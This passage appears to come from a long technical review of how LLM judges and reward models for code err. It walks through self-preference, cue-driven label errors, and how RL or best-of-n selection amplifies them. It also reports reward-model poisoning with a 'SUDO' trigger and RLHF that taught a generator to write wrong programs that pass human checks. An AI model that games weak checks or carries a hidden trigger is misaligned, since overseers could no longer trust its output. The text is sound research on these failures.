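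These figures leave out much of the order effect. Atla Selene 1, the best judge for chat, has an overall accuracy of only 24.4 per cent on chat pairs. Guessing would score about 50 per cent, so the overall figure presumably counts every inconsistent or invalid answer as wrong. If so, Atla Selene 1 gave a usable, consistent answer for only about 36 per cent of the chat pairs.

On 30 shared examples per setting, the majority choice of a group of human annotators matched the original developer's for 83.3 per cent of completions, 66.7 per cent of edits and 70.0 per cent of chats. The sample is very small, but it suggests that people cannot predict developers' choices for edits and chat very well.

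*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* measures how much developers and LLM judges value features such as error handling and clarity. A language model marked which of two answers had more of each feature. Logistic regressions, fitted separately to the developers' choices and to each judge's choices, then estimated the weight of each feature in those choices. Eight features had significantly different weights for judges and developers. In chat, judges preferred longer explanations of the code, whereas developers preferred shorter ones and cared more about details specific to their problem. In both completions and edits, judges gave too little weight to explicit, clear code.

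The method finds associations, not causes. If longer explanations tend to accompany some other quality that judges like, the regression may attribute that quality's effect to length. Shortening the explanation while leaving the code unchanged would be a better test of whether length itself affects the verdict.

None of these disagreements is in itself a faulty preference, because developers' taste is not a definitive standard. One of the eight differences may count in the judges' favour, because for completions they gave more weight than developers did to whether the code is functionally and logically correct, as a judge of correctness should.

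Favoring longer explanations leads to faulty preferences only if it also sways a judge that is asked which program is correct. Moon and colleagues used programs with known results, so they could identify when a judge had accepted an incorrect program, regardless of its comments. The developer study had no such check, so it cannot show how many of its disagreements involved code that failed.

### Does a judge favour its own code?

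Judges often choose their own programs, and strong judges are usually right to do so. It is much less certain whether judges also give their own work an unfair advantage.

Experiments on text supported the idea that models favour their own answers. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, reported that GPT-4 preferred its own summaries in 59 per cent of comparisons and another's in 18 per cent, with the rest ambiguous. These figures cannot show whether GPT-4's summaries were better. As *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out, a model that writes better answers will prefer its own even if it judges fairly. For code, tests can show which answer is better.

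*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) had eleven judges, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, write programs for the tasks in MBPP+. Each judge then compared its own programs with those of seven other models, seeing each pair in both orders. The judges were not told who wrote the programs and could declare a tie. Judges that wrote correct programs more often also judged more accurately (correlation 0.90) and chose their own programs more often (correlation 0.77).

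Chen and colleagues then looked only at pairs in which exactly one program was correct. They calculated two figures:

- The legitimate share is the percentage of a judge's choices of its own program in which that program was the correct one.
- The harmful rate is the percentage of pairs with a wrong program by the judge and a correct one by the other model in which the judge still chose its own.

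Across MBPP+ and a test of factual knowledge, the largest Qwen and Llama judges were right in about 81 to 89 per cent of the cases where they chose their own answer (the legitimate share). But on MBPP+, large judges still chose their own code roughly 50 to 75 per cent of the time when it was the wrong one (the harmful rate).

A high legitimate share may only mean that the judge writes better code than its competitors. If a judge always chose its own program without reading either one, and its program was the correct one in 80 of 100 pairs, its legitimate share would be 80 per cent. Its harmful rate would be 100 per cent, because it would also choose its own program in the other 20 pairs.

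The harmful rate has a different problem, because it covers only tasks that the judge itself got wrong. A judge that misread the task when writing its program may well misread it again when judging, and would then prefer any program based on the same misunderstanding. The resulting faulty preference would not come from favouritism. A researcher could separate the two causes by showing the judge another model's program with the same fault. This experiment cannot separate them, because every pair contained one of the judge's own programs.

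When judges reasoned step by step before their verdict, the harmful rate fell, and models trained for long reasoning had the lowest rates. This fits the idea of a repeated misunderstanding, since rereading the task carefully would correct one. It does not prove the idea, because rereading might also weaken a bias towards familiar-looking code.

Crupi and colleagues found hardly any self-preference when judges assessed one program at a time. They compared the share of programs that each judge accepted with the share that passed the tests. GPT-4-turbo's acceptance rate for its own Java programs was 41 percentage points above their pass rate, compared with 19 to 35 points for programs by seven other models. The difference was statistically significant, but they class its size as negligible. The other reliable judges in the study did not favour their own code.

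All eight judges underrated human-written code by this measure, GPT-4-turbo by 47 points. Much of this is built into the measure, because the human programs were the benchmark's reference solutions, and if they all pass the tests, a judge can err only by rejecting them. But in that case GPT-4-turbo accepted only about 53 per cent of the human solutions, compared with 72 per cent of all the Java programs that passed. Part of this gap may arise because models succeed mostly on easier tasks. If the rest is a real preference for model-written code, it would also lower judges' scores on CodePrefBench's correctness pairs, where the correct programs are human-written.

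A judge could also favour a program because a label names the judge as its author. In *Bias in the Loop*, a note that A came from the judge's own model family had almost no effect on verdicts in code generation. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a clear effect outside code. Ten models rated sets of story constraints, which carry no trace of an author's writing style. The models did not favour their own sets when the author was hidden. When labels were added, they scored sets labelled as their own higher and sets labelled as another model's lower, even when the labels were false.

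## What does a reward model learn from faulty labels?

A reward model can average out faulty labels that occur at random, but it learns the ones that follow a pattern. If a judge usually prefers incorrect programs that have a certain feature, a reward model trained on its labels will learn to reward that feature. This follows from the mathematics of the standard training method. Experiments with code are consistent with it, but none separates the effect of faulty labels from the other influences on a reward model.

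### How labels become scores

Most reward models that score one program at a time use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise comparisons into scores. It gives each program a score *r* and assumes that the chance of a label favouring A over B depends only on the difference between the two scores. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) gives the usual form, in which that chance is the logistic function of the difference:

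```
P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(r(A) - r(B))))
```

The difference r(A) − r(B) is the margin. A margin of 0 means a 50 per cent chance that the label favours A, a margin of 2.20 means 90 per cent, and a margin of −2.20 means 10 per cent. Adding the same number to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the margin.

During training, each label adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the chosen program. The penalty is 0.01 if that probability was 99 per cent and 4.6 if it was 1 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the average penalty as small as possible.

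### Errors that occur at random

If every pair contains one correct and one incorrect program, and the judge mislabels 20 per cent of the pairs at random, the correct program wins 80 out of every 100 comparisons. A reward model that gives the correct program a 99 per cent chance of winning has an average penalty of 0.93, mostly from the 20 faulty labels. The average penalty falls to 0.54 at 90 per cent and reaches its minimum of 0.50 at 80 per cent.

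The margin that corresponds to 80 per cent is ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. Because this is positive, the reward model gives the correct program the higher score in every pair, even though a fifth of the labels were wrong.

Random errors shrink the margin. With 40 per cent of the labels wrong, it would be only 0.41, and the model would need many more labels to detect such a small difference reliably. But the order of the programs stays correct as long as the judge is right more than half the time.

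### The same number of errors, tied to a cue

Now suppose that the judge's error rate varies between pairs. On 80 per cent of the pairs, it prefers the incorrect program 10 per cent of the time. On the other 20 per cent, the incorrect program carries a surface cue, such as a reassuring comment, and the judge prefers it 60 per cent of the time. The total error rate is again 20 per cent (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 60).

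| Pairs | Share of all pairs | Faulty labels | Margin of the correct program | Program with the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors only | 100% | 20% | ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 | Correct one, always |
| Cue example: no cue | 80% | 10% | ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 | Correct one, always |
| Cue example: cue on the incorrect program | 20% | 60% | ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41 | Incorrect one, always |

The reward model makes the judge's weakness worse. In pairs with the cue, the judge still chose the correct program 40 per cent of the time, but a model that always picks the program with the higher score never chooses the correct one. More labels from the same judge would not help, because they would only confirm that the correct program's score is lower.

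The reward model has learned to reward the cue more than correctness. Correctness adds 2.20 points to a program's score. When the incorrect program has the cue, the correct one falls 0.41 points behind, so the cue must add about 2.60. If the cue appeared on the correct program instead, that program would lead by about 4.80 points, and the reward model would look extremely reliable.

A developer who tests the reward model on fresh labels from the same judge could easily miss the problem. The model trained on random errors would agree with 80 per cent of those labels, since it is always right and the judge is right 80 per cent of the time. The model that had learned the cue would agree with 84 per cent, because it also makes the judge's most common mistake.

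A cue has to be strong to reverse a ranking in this way. In the earlier calculation for GPT-4o, adding the comment "correct code" to only the incorrect program raised the share of faulty labels from about 10 to 15 per cent. That lowers the average margin from 2.24 to 1.75, which is still well above zero. The comment could still reverse the ranking of harder pairs, which start with a smaller margin.

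The large judges in the study by Chen and colleagues mostly chose their own program even when it was wrong. If a reward model can recognise the judge's style, labels affected by this self-preference could teach it to prefer that style to correctness.

### What the example assumes

The calculation assumes that each pair has exactly one correct program, that labels are unlimited and that the reward model can detect both correctness and the cue. The last assumption is generous. A reward model that could detect the cue but not correctness would choose at random on the pairs without the cue and be wrong on all the others. Its accuracy would be 40 per cent, half the judge's.

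A real model may also memorise individual labels instead of learning the overall frequencies, especially if it is trained on the same labels many times. It would then repeat some of the random errors too.

Label errors can be harmless even when they are more common on some pairs than on others. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates labellers who make more mistakes when two answers are close in quality. The chance of a correct label is the logistic function of β times the true difference in quality, where β measures the labeller's skill. At β = 0 the labeller guesses, and at a very high β the labels are almost perfect. For any β above zero, the labeller still picks the better answer more often than not, so an ideal fit would recover the right order.

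The choice of penalty can also matter. *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022) studies ranking when the labels of good and bad items flip at different rates. The paper proves that penalties with a certain symmetry keep the right order under such noise, and shows that some common penalties without it do not. The penalty of RankNet, an older ranking method, has the same logistic form as the one described above and lacks this symmetry. The proof therefore doesn't cover it, though this doesn't show that it fails.

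Even accurate comparisons can produce a wrong ranking. *AnyRank* (2026), a paper about ranking robot control policies, simulates one policy that succeeds completely in 70 per cent of trials and fails in the rest, and another that always scores 0.85. The first has the lower average but wins 70 per cent of the head-to-head trials. The Bradley–Terry fit therefore ranks it higher, and more data only increases the statistical confidence in that ranking. Efficiency labels could have the same problem if each one came from timing two programs on a single random input, because a program that is usually slightly faster can be far slower on a few inputs.

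### Training labels that nobody tested

*Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* describes something close to a test of this question. Liu and colleagues used a method called CodeFavor to train preference models on labels from a language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and then measured the trained models against CodePrefBench's oracles. Llama-3-70B-Instruct acted as a critic on two sources of code, one of which was a set of commits that it had filtered and rewritten into pairs.

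The other source was larger and involved no human code. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a smaller model, wrote a draft for each of 50,661 programming instructions. The critic checked each draft for one significant weakness in correctness, efficiency, security or conciseness. If it found one, it stated a criterion and wrote a revised program, which became the preferred one in the pair. It judged 17.9 per cent of the drafts good enough and revised the rest, which gave 41,595 pairs.

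In one example, the draft counts the words in a text with a loop and a dictionary. The critic accepted that the draft was correct but rewrote it with `Counter`, from Python's standard library, under the criterion "The code should be concise and efficient." The new version is shorter and probably faster on a long text, but on the nine-word sentence in the instruction, setting up the `Counter` could take more time than it saves.

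Liu and colleagues report no tests or timings of the revisions, so nobody knows how many of these labels are faulty. A draft that the critic wrongly approves produces no label. A faulty label arises when the critic breaks a working program or introduces a new fault while repairing another.

CodeFavor models answer "A" or "B" instead of giving each program a Bradley–Terry score, but the arithmetic is much the same. Training pushes the probability of "A" towards how often A wins in similar pairs, and the model chooses whichever answer has a probability above half. Liu and colleagues included every pair in both orders so that the model could not learn to use a program's position to predict the label.

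### Do the trained models repeat their critic's mistakes?

CodeFavor models made the same wrong choices as Claude on the palindrome and `exec` pairs, and DeepSeek also got the palindrome pair wrong. But neither Claude nor DeepSeek supplied any of the training labels, so these cases do not show that a model inherited errors from its labels. Different language models may misjudge the same programs. To test for inherited errors, a researcher could run the critic on all the benchmark pairs and count how often the trained model repeats the critic's mistakes. The untrained base model would need the same check, because it might have made those mistakes anyway.

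### Comments in the training data

Liu and colleagues normally removed the comments from the critic's pairs, because comments written by a language model might make faulty code look correct. They tested this decision by keeping the comments in the training data, in the test programs or in both. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

| Base model | Comments in training | Comments in test | Correctness | Efficiency | Security |
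|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo (12B) | no | no | 63.0 | 68.8 | 95.2 |
| | no | yes | 59.1 | 69.3 | 95.7 |
| | yes | yes | 52.1 | 64.5 | 94.7 |
| | yes | no | 55.8 | 57.4 | 94.2 |
| Mistral 7B | no | no | 59.5 | 69.3 | 91.8 |
| | no | yes | 53.3 | 67.6 | 90.3 |
| | yes | yes | 60.5 | 67.6 | 79.2 |
| | yes | no | 63.2 | 60.2 | 80.2 |

With comments in both training and testing, Mistral Nemo's accuracy on correctness fell from 63.0 per cent to 52.1, which is hardly better than guessing, while its accuracy on security barely changed. Mistral 7B, trained on the same data, lost more than 12 points on security. It gained one point on correctness, which could easily be chance. These seem to be single training runs, so some of the difference between the two models may disappear in repeat runs.

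Comments could mislead a model in this way even if every label were right. In the critic's pairs, the 70-billion-parameter model always wrote the preferred program and the 8-billion-parameter model always wrote the rejected one. If the larger model comments in a recognisable style, that style predicts the label perfectly during training. It does not help the model judge the benchmark pairs, in which other models and people wrote the programs.

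The efficiency results fit this explanation. Both models trained with comments lost about seven points on efficiency when the comments were removed from the test programs, as would happen if the models had come to rely on them. On correctness, both did slightly better without the comments. Comments may therefore have helped the models judge efficiency but interfered with their judgments of correctness.

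### One model as author and critic

In another experiment, the same model wrote the drafts and reviewed them. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral Nemo on each set of pairs.

| Author of drafts | Critic | Drafts judged good enough | Correctness | Efficiency | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | 17.9% | 59.8 | 70.5 | 95.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B | 27.2% | 58.9 | 58.8 | 87.0 |
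| Llama-3-70B | Llama-3-70B | 21.6% | 60.7 | 70.2 | 89.4 |

Both models approved more drafts when they reviewed their own work, and the average accuracy of the trained model fell from 75.3 per cent to 68.2 per cent with one and 73.4 per cent with the other. Accuracy on correctness barely changed, so the losses were in efficiency and security. Liu and colleagues link the higher approval rates to earlier findings that models favour their own output.

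The critic's strength could explain the 8B result equally well. A weaker critic misses more faults, whoever wrote the program, and its revisions are more likely to be wrong. In the last row, the critic stayed the same but the drafts came from a stronger model. Those drafts probably contained fewer faults, so approving more of them may have been reasonable. A critic as strong as Llama-3-70B but from a different model family would make a better comparison.

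Using one model for both jobs also removes the difference in authorship between the preferred and rejected programs. If the trained models had been relying heavily on the larger model's style, this change might have helped them, but they did no better on any criterion by more than a point. (The normal training data had no comments, which removes much of that style anyway.)

### Students that beat their teacher

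Some CodeFavor models outperformed their critic, which is the best evidence that reward models don't simply inherit their critic's faults. The critic, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, scored 55.7 per cent on correctness when choosing between two programs in CodePrefBench. All eight final CodeFavor models scored higher, although they have only 7 to 12 billion parameters. Most led by one to three points, which could be due to chance, but one based on Mistral 7B scored 62.4 per cent. Four of the eight also had a higher average over correctness, efficiency and security, by at most 1.6 points.

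Random errors in the labels could explain this, because a model that averages them out can become more accurate than the labels. Another possible explanation is that the labels were more accurate than the critic's benchmark score of 55.7 per cent suggests. That score measures how well the critic chooses between two finished programs, but it made most of its labels by revising a single program, and it may be better at revising than at choosing.

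The benchmark may also have favoured the trained models. They had learned to reject programs written by a small language model, and only the incorrect programs in CodePrefBench's correctness pairs came from language models. A trained model could therefore gain a few points by recognising model-written code, without detecting its faults.

The choice of training pairs also affected the scores. With Mistral Nemo as the base model, a classifier trained only on commits scored 54.5 per cent on correctness and 79.3 per cent on efficiency, while one trained only on the critic's revisions scored 59.8 and 70.5 per cent. These differences could arise without faulty labels, since one set may have contained more useful examples of a particular criterion.

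### Biases in other reward models

Reward models for ordinary text also respond to features unrelated to whether an answer is right. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them, four of which were near the top of the field. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 per cent when the correct answer began by admitting uncertainty. The older model favoured long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that preference, penalised long answers instead, sometimes so much that they preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. This suggests that training data can change the direction of a reward model's bias, and that a correction can go too far.

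The bias must depend partly on the language model that developers start from, as well as on the labels. Three of the reward models came from the same training process but started from different language models. On questions they could otherwise get right, these models favoured a wrong answer suggested by the user in 24, 31 and 43 per cent of cases.

All five models also gave slightly higher or lower scores to answers that resembled the writing of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. Fein and colleagues suspect that the reward models learned these styles from the training data, but did not trace the effect to particular labels.

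Deliberately poisoned labels give clearer evidence that a reward model can learn a cue from its labels. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* examines reward models whose training data an attacker has poisoned. The word "SUDO" in the user's question is enough to make such a model prefer the worse answer. A judge's accidental errors would rarely be so consistent, so this result doesn't show how often faulty labels teach a cue in practice. The paper also reversed preferences without poisoning, by adding a warning to the better answer and a sentence calling the worse one "helpful and safe". That sentence works much like the "correct code" comment in the experiments by Moon and colleagues.

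### Five criteria instead of one

Many weaknesses in reward models for code arise because their training covered only correctness, a simpler cause than faulty labels. The main evidence comes from Themis, a set of six reward models that Paul and colleagues released in May 2026. The models have 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and score code in eight programming languages on five criteria: correctness, speed, memory use, readability and security.

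Each Themis model starts from a Qwen3 language model and goes through two stages of training. The first uses about 110,000 general preferences, mostly about how helpful or relevant an answer is. The second uses more than 350,000 preferences about code, and the prompt usually names one of the five criteria.

The penalty is the Bradley–Terry one plus two terms. One term keeps the model able to generate the preferred answers. The other keeps the scores centred near zero, which the Bradley–Terry formula does not do by itself.

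Most of the code labels rest on more than a judge's choice between two programs. About 127,000 pairs come from commits that projects accepted and for which several language models agreed on what was improved. Another 55,000 come from programs in which a language model deliberately inserted a bug. For many of the speed and memory pairs, Paul and colleagues used measurements and required the preferred program to be at least five times as efficient.

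They then tested Themis and dozens of other reward models on about 8,900 pairs. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each model gave the better program the higher score. Guessing would give 50%.

| Reward model | Correctness | Speed | Memory | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceCodeRM-7B | 82.5 | 55.5 | 60.6 | 59.4 | 57.6 |
| AceCodeRM-32B | 73.7 | 57.9 | 40.5 | 46.4 | 49.5 |
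| CodeScaler-8B | 87.4 | 61.3 | 72.3 | 73.4 | 73.3 |
| Athene-RM-70B | 87.7 | 67.1 | 77.2 | 75.5 | 78.3 |
| Themis-RM-8B, correctness pairs only | 90.3 | 58.8 | 70.1 | 62.3 | 75.6 |
| Themis-RM-8B | 91.8 | 83.7 | 92.0 | 86.1 | 93.3 |
| Themis-RM-32B | 94.3 | 85.0 | 95.2 | 87.6 | 94.6 |

AceCodeRM-7B is good at recognising correct programs but little better than guessing on speed and security. Paul and colleagues list the AceCodeRM models among those whose labels come from running programs, so the labels do not contain a judge's mistaken opinions about speed or security that could explain these weaknesses. Such labels can still be wrong if the tests are bad.

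The fifth row of the table gives more direct evidence, from a version of Themis-RM-8B that Paul and colleagues trained only on the pairs about correctness. Its accuracy was just over a point lower than the full version's on correctness, but 25 points lower on speed and 18 points lower on security. Both versions used the same base model and training method. The narrower version had fewer pairs to learn from, which may account for some of the difference, but its accuracy on correctness shows that it had enough to learn that criterion well.

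A narrowly trained reward model can even do worse than guessing. AceCodeRM-32B gave the higher score to the program with better memory use in only 40.5 per cent of 289 pairs, which is too low to be explained by chance. It presumably learned to reward something that tends to go with heavier memory use. The ranking is reversed, as in the example with the cue, although nobody had labelled the training pairs for memory use.

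Themis also did well on a robustness test that used pairs of correct and incorrect programs altered to fool a judge. Themis-RM-32B chose the correct program a little over 80 per cent of the time, while several strong general-purpose reward models scored close to chance. Larger Themis models were much harder to fool than smaller ones. CodeScaler-8B, another model trained with feedback from running programs, did about as well as Themis-RM-8B, so training on many criteria doesn't seem necessary for this kind of robustness.

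### How far to trust the Themis scores

Paul and colleagues tested their own models on data collected in much the same way as the training data, an advantage the other reward models did not have. To avoid direct overlap, they used later commits from different projects for the benchmark and removed training examples whose instructions shared long phrases with it. But they selected both sets of commits by the same procedure, and a language model wrote the instructions for both from the same template.

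The effect is likely to be largest for security, where 769 of the 991 test pairs come from commits. The language models that checked these commits saw which version was newer and read the developer's description of the change. Their prompt included a warning that the description might be inaccurate, but this information still resembles the "refined revision" note that swayed some judges in *Bias in the Loop*. If the models approved some commits that did not improve security, the training set and the benchmark would contain the same kind of faulty label, and Themis would score higher by reproducing the mistake.

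The speed scores are less open to this objection. More than 80 per cent of the 1,309 speed pairs come from existing datasets built on measured performance, so a language model did not decide which program in those pairs was faster. But many of these programs come from the same programming contests as the training data, so Themis may do less well on other kinds of software.

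## What happens when a code generator is trained against such a reward model?

Training a code generator against a reward model can make a rare mistake common, because the generator's output shifts towards programs with high scores, including any wrong programs that the reward model overrates. Two calculations show how large this effect can be in theory. In experiments, reward models with nearly the same accuracy have produced very different generators, although some quite inaccurate ones have still led to better code.

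### Picking the best of sixteen

Best-of-n selection is the simplest case because the generator doesn't change. Suppose 5 per cent of a generator's programs for some task are wrong but score higher than all the others under the reward model. The probability that a batch of 16 independent samples contains none of these programs is 0.95^16, or about 0.44. In the other 56 per cent of batches, the reward model selects one of them.

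The chance that one of these wrong programs wins is 19 per cent with 4 samples and 96 per cent with 64. Drawing more samples, which normally improves the result, here makes a wrong program almost certain. Random scores would do less damage, because one of these programs would then win 5 per cent of the time, however large the batch.

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, saw something similar with software agents, models that repair code in real repositories over many steps. Their reward models read the record of an attempt and estimate the probability that it succeeded. Some of those trained on fewer than 5,000 attempts made worse selections as the number of candidate attempts grew. Shum and colleagues suggest that a larger batch is more likely to contain an unfamiliar attempt, and that a single wrong attempt with a very high score is enough to spoil the selection.

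The final reward model, trained on about 100,000 attempts, did much better. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks, Qwen3-Coder-Flash solved 51.6 per cent with a single attempt and 62.0 per cent when the reward model chose among 32 attempts.

### From 5 per cent to 75

Reinforcement learning changes the generator. Developers often include a penalty for moving away from the original model, so that the generator does not forget how to write sensible code. The usual penalty is β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. The generator that achieves the best balance of reward and penalty has a simple form:

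```
new probability of a program  ∝  old probability × exp(reward / β)
```

Training therefore multiplies the odds between two kinds of program by exp(reward gap / β). In the earlier example, the wrong program led by 0.405 points when it carried the cue. If β is 0.1, the odds in its favour grow by a factor of exp(4.05), or about 57. Its share of the samples would then rise from, say, 5 per cent (odds of 5 to 95) to about 75 per cent (odds of 3 to 1).

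| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of wrong programs, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 57 | 75% |
| 0.05 | 3,300 | 99% |

The same training would help on tasks where the wrong program has no cue. There the correct program leads by 2.20 points, and with β at 0.1 the generator would almost never write the wrong one. A generator could therefore get better on most tasks and much worse on a few, while its average pass rate rose.

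Both calculations assume that a task has only two kinds of program, that all programs of one kind get the same score, and that training reaches its optimum. Real training stops earlier and can only reinforce programs that the generator samples. The effect of a given β also depends on the scale of the rewards, which developers often adjust.

The calculation also assumes that no correct program carries the cue, and this assumption matters even more. Correctness is worth 2.20 points in the example and the cue about 2.60, so a correct program with the cue would score highest. Suppose that 1 per cent of the samples are correct programs with the cue, 5 per cent are wrong programs with the cue and 94 per cent are correct programs without it. With β at 0.1, the optimum puts nearly all the probability on correct programs with the cue, so the generator learns only a harmless habit if the cue is a reassuring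 comment.

Best-of-16 selection would still return a wrong program in 48 per cent of batches, because most batches contain no correct program with the cue. In reinforcement learning, the danger is greatest when the cue conflicts with correctness, for example when a program looks simpler because it ignores an edge case. It is also high when the generator cannot solve the task but can easily add the cue.

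### What DPO does to the two programs

In theory, direct preference optimisation (DPO) gives the same result without a reward model. If 60 per cent of the labels on such pairs favour the wrong program, the ideal solution multiplies the odds by the same factor of 57.

However, DPO controls only the relative odds of the two programs in a pair, and those odds can change while both programs become less likely. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three possible answers, where the training data contain only the label "first over second".

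| | First answer (preferred) | Second answer (rejected) | Third answer (in no pair) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| One perfect DPO solution | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Imitating the preferred answer | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In the second row, the rejected answer never occurs, which satisfies the label perfectly, but the preferred answer is also rarer than before. Yin and colleagues observed the same pattern in real training when they ran DPO on three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, using 2,500 pairs about correctness or efficiency. The average log-probability fell for both the preferred and the rejected programs, and it fell most for the rejected programs and others like them. The lost probability moves to whichever output was already most likely under the model.

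Yin and colleagues' result suggests that if a faulty label marked the correct program as rejected, DPO would suppress that program and similar ones, though they did not test faulty labels. The incorrect program might not become more common. Whether the generator then writes good or bad code would depend on what it already tended to write.

### Good at selecting, bad at training

A reward model that selects well can still be a poor guide for reinforcement learning. Shum and colleagues compared two that were almost equally good at picking the best attempt:

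| | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from selection | 4.7 points | 4.5 points |
| AUC | 0.095 higher than B's | |
| Calibration error | about a third of B's | |
| Training attempts | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Successful to failed attempts | 2 to 1 | 1 to 4 |
| Sources of the attempts | several models and datasets | one dataset, without the agent's own attempts |
| Reinforcement learning | steady improvement | collapse |

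AUC is the probability that the reward model scores a randomly chosen successful attempt higher than a randomly chosen failed one. Calibration is how closely the scores match real success rates. In a perfectly calibrated model, 90 per cent of attempts with a score of 0.9 succeed.

Selection depends only on which attempt ranks first, but reinforcement learning uses the score of every attempt, so mistakes further down the ranking also affect the generator. Model B often gave low scores to successful attempts and high scores to failed ones.

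The comparison cannot show whether ranking or calibration mattered more, because A was better at both. Calibration alone is not enough to train the generator. If half of all attempts succeed, a reward model that gives every attempt 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but the generator learns nothing from it. Shum and colleagues are therefore wrong to argue in an appendix that a perfectly calibrated reward would, on average, push the generator in the same direction as the true answers.

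Good calibration can hide a systematic error. For example, a reward model might give a score of 0.7 to two equally large groups of attempts. Attempts with a certain cue succeed 50 per cent of the time, and those without it succeed 90 per cent of the time. The average is 70 per cent, so the score looks well calibrated, but the model overrates attempts with the cue.

In their main experiment, Shum and colleagues trained the same agent with four different rewards. The table shows the percentage of tasks it solved afterwards.

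| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated reward model | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

Training with SWE-RM alone worked about as well as training with tests alone. Combining the two worked best, reaching 54.8 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8 for tests alone. Under the combined reward, an attempt that failed the tests could never outscore one that passed.

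The poorly calibrated reward model led to scores roughly half as high as the combination's on two of the four benchmarks. Shum and colleagues had trained it on only 5,000 attempts, all from one dataset, so calibration was probably not its only weakness. The experiments show how much a bad reward model can harm a generator, but they don't show that an AI judge's errors would produce such a model, because the labels for all of these reward models came from test results.

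### Right choices for bad reasons

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, also found that a reward model's accuracy was a poor guide to the results of training against it, though their data are mostly general chat, with little code. They studied reward models that write out their reasons before choosing between two answers. RRM-32B, a model trained specifically for judging, and Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose model, scored within a point of each other on three standard tests.

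Lai and colleagues then used each reward model to train Qwen3-8B. The reward rose steadily both times. The trained model's average score on tests of science, code, instruction following and general ability went up with Qwen3-14B as the reward model but collapsed with RRM-32B.

Their explanation is that RRM-32B often made the right choice for an unsound reason. In their example, someone writes that a presentation went terribly, and the better answer is sympathetic but also uses a bulleted list. If a reward model prefers that answer because of the list, its label is still correct, so an accuracy test doesn't detect the flaw. But a generator trained against that model can earn the same reward by writing lists without any sympathy.

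The same could happen with code. In the earlier pair about repeated items in a list, Claude correctly chose the program that stopped early but overlooked the copies that program made. If a reward model always favoured an early return, a generator could learn to add one even where the copying made the program slower overall.

Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference reason for each label and checked whether the reward model's reason agreed with it. On HelpSteer3, one of the three tests, 59 per cent of RRM-32B's correct choices failed this check, compared with 40 per cent of Qwen3-14B's. The share of pairs for which a reward model gave both a correct choice and a sound reason had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the test, with the performance of the generators trained against it. Accuracy alone had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38.

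These correlations come from only a few reward models, so one very bad failure, like RRM-32B's, can change them a lot. Gemini also wrote the reference reasons that it used as the standard, so a reward model that gives reasons similar to Gemini's may have an advantage, although Lai and colleagues compared Gemini's checks with those of human annotators.

They then trained reward models that earned a reward only if both the choice and the reason were right. Training generators against these models raised the generators' average score, but the results for code were mixed. Before training, Qwen3-8B scored 50.8 per cent on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems. The next table gives its scores after training.

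| Reward model | 8 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training as a judge | 48.8 | 50.5 |
| Trained on choices only | 47.4 | 50.1 |
| Trained on choices and reasons | 51.5 | 49.4 |

Checking the reasons helped with the smaller reward model but not with the larger one. Only one of the six generators got better at code, which isn't very surprising, since their training prompts came from general chat conversations.

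### Wrong programs that pass inspection

One experiment shows that training against a weak check can make the remaining mistakes harder to find. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on problems from APPS, a programming benchmark with an average of 34 tests per problem.

Wen and colleagues rewarded the generator whenever its program passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark, meaning the two that the original model's programs passed most often, instead of using a reward from people or an AI judge. They chose this reward because they had observed that people checking programs in limited time wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests. The reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as two people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). The full set of tests correlated less well, at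 0.49.

Ten students with Python experience then assessed programs from before and after training. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it and write tests. Training raised the share of programs they approved by 14.3 percentage points but barely changed the share that was correct. The students' error rate rose from 31.3 to 45.7 per cent. On problems that the model failed both before and after training, the share of wrong programs they approved rose by 18.3 points.

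The trained generator wrote partly wrong programs that still passed the students' own tests. Its code was also less readable and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for. Training reinforced every program that passed two easy tests, including many that were wrong in ways such tests do not reveal, so the generator did not need any intention to deceive.

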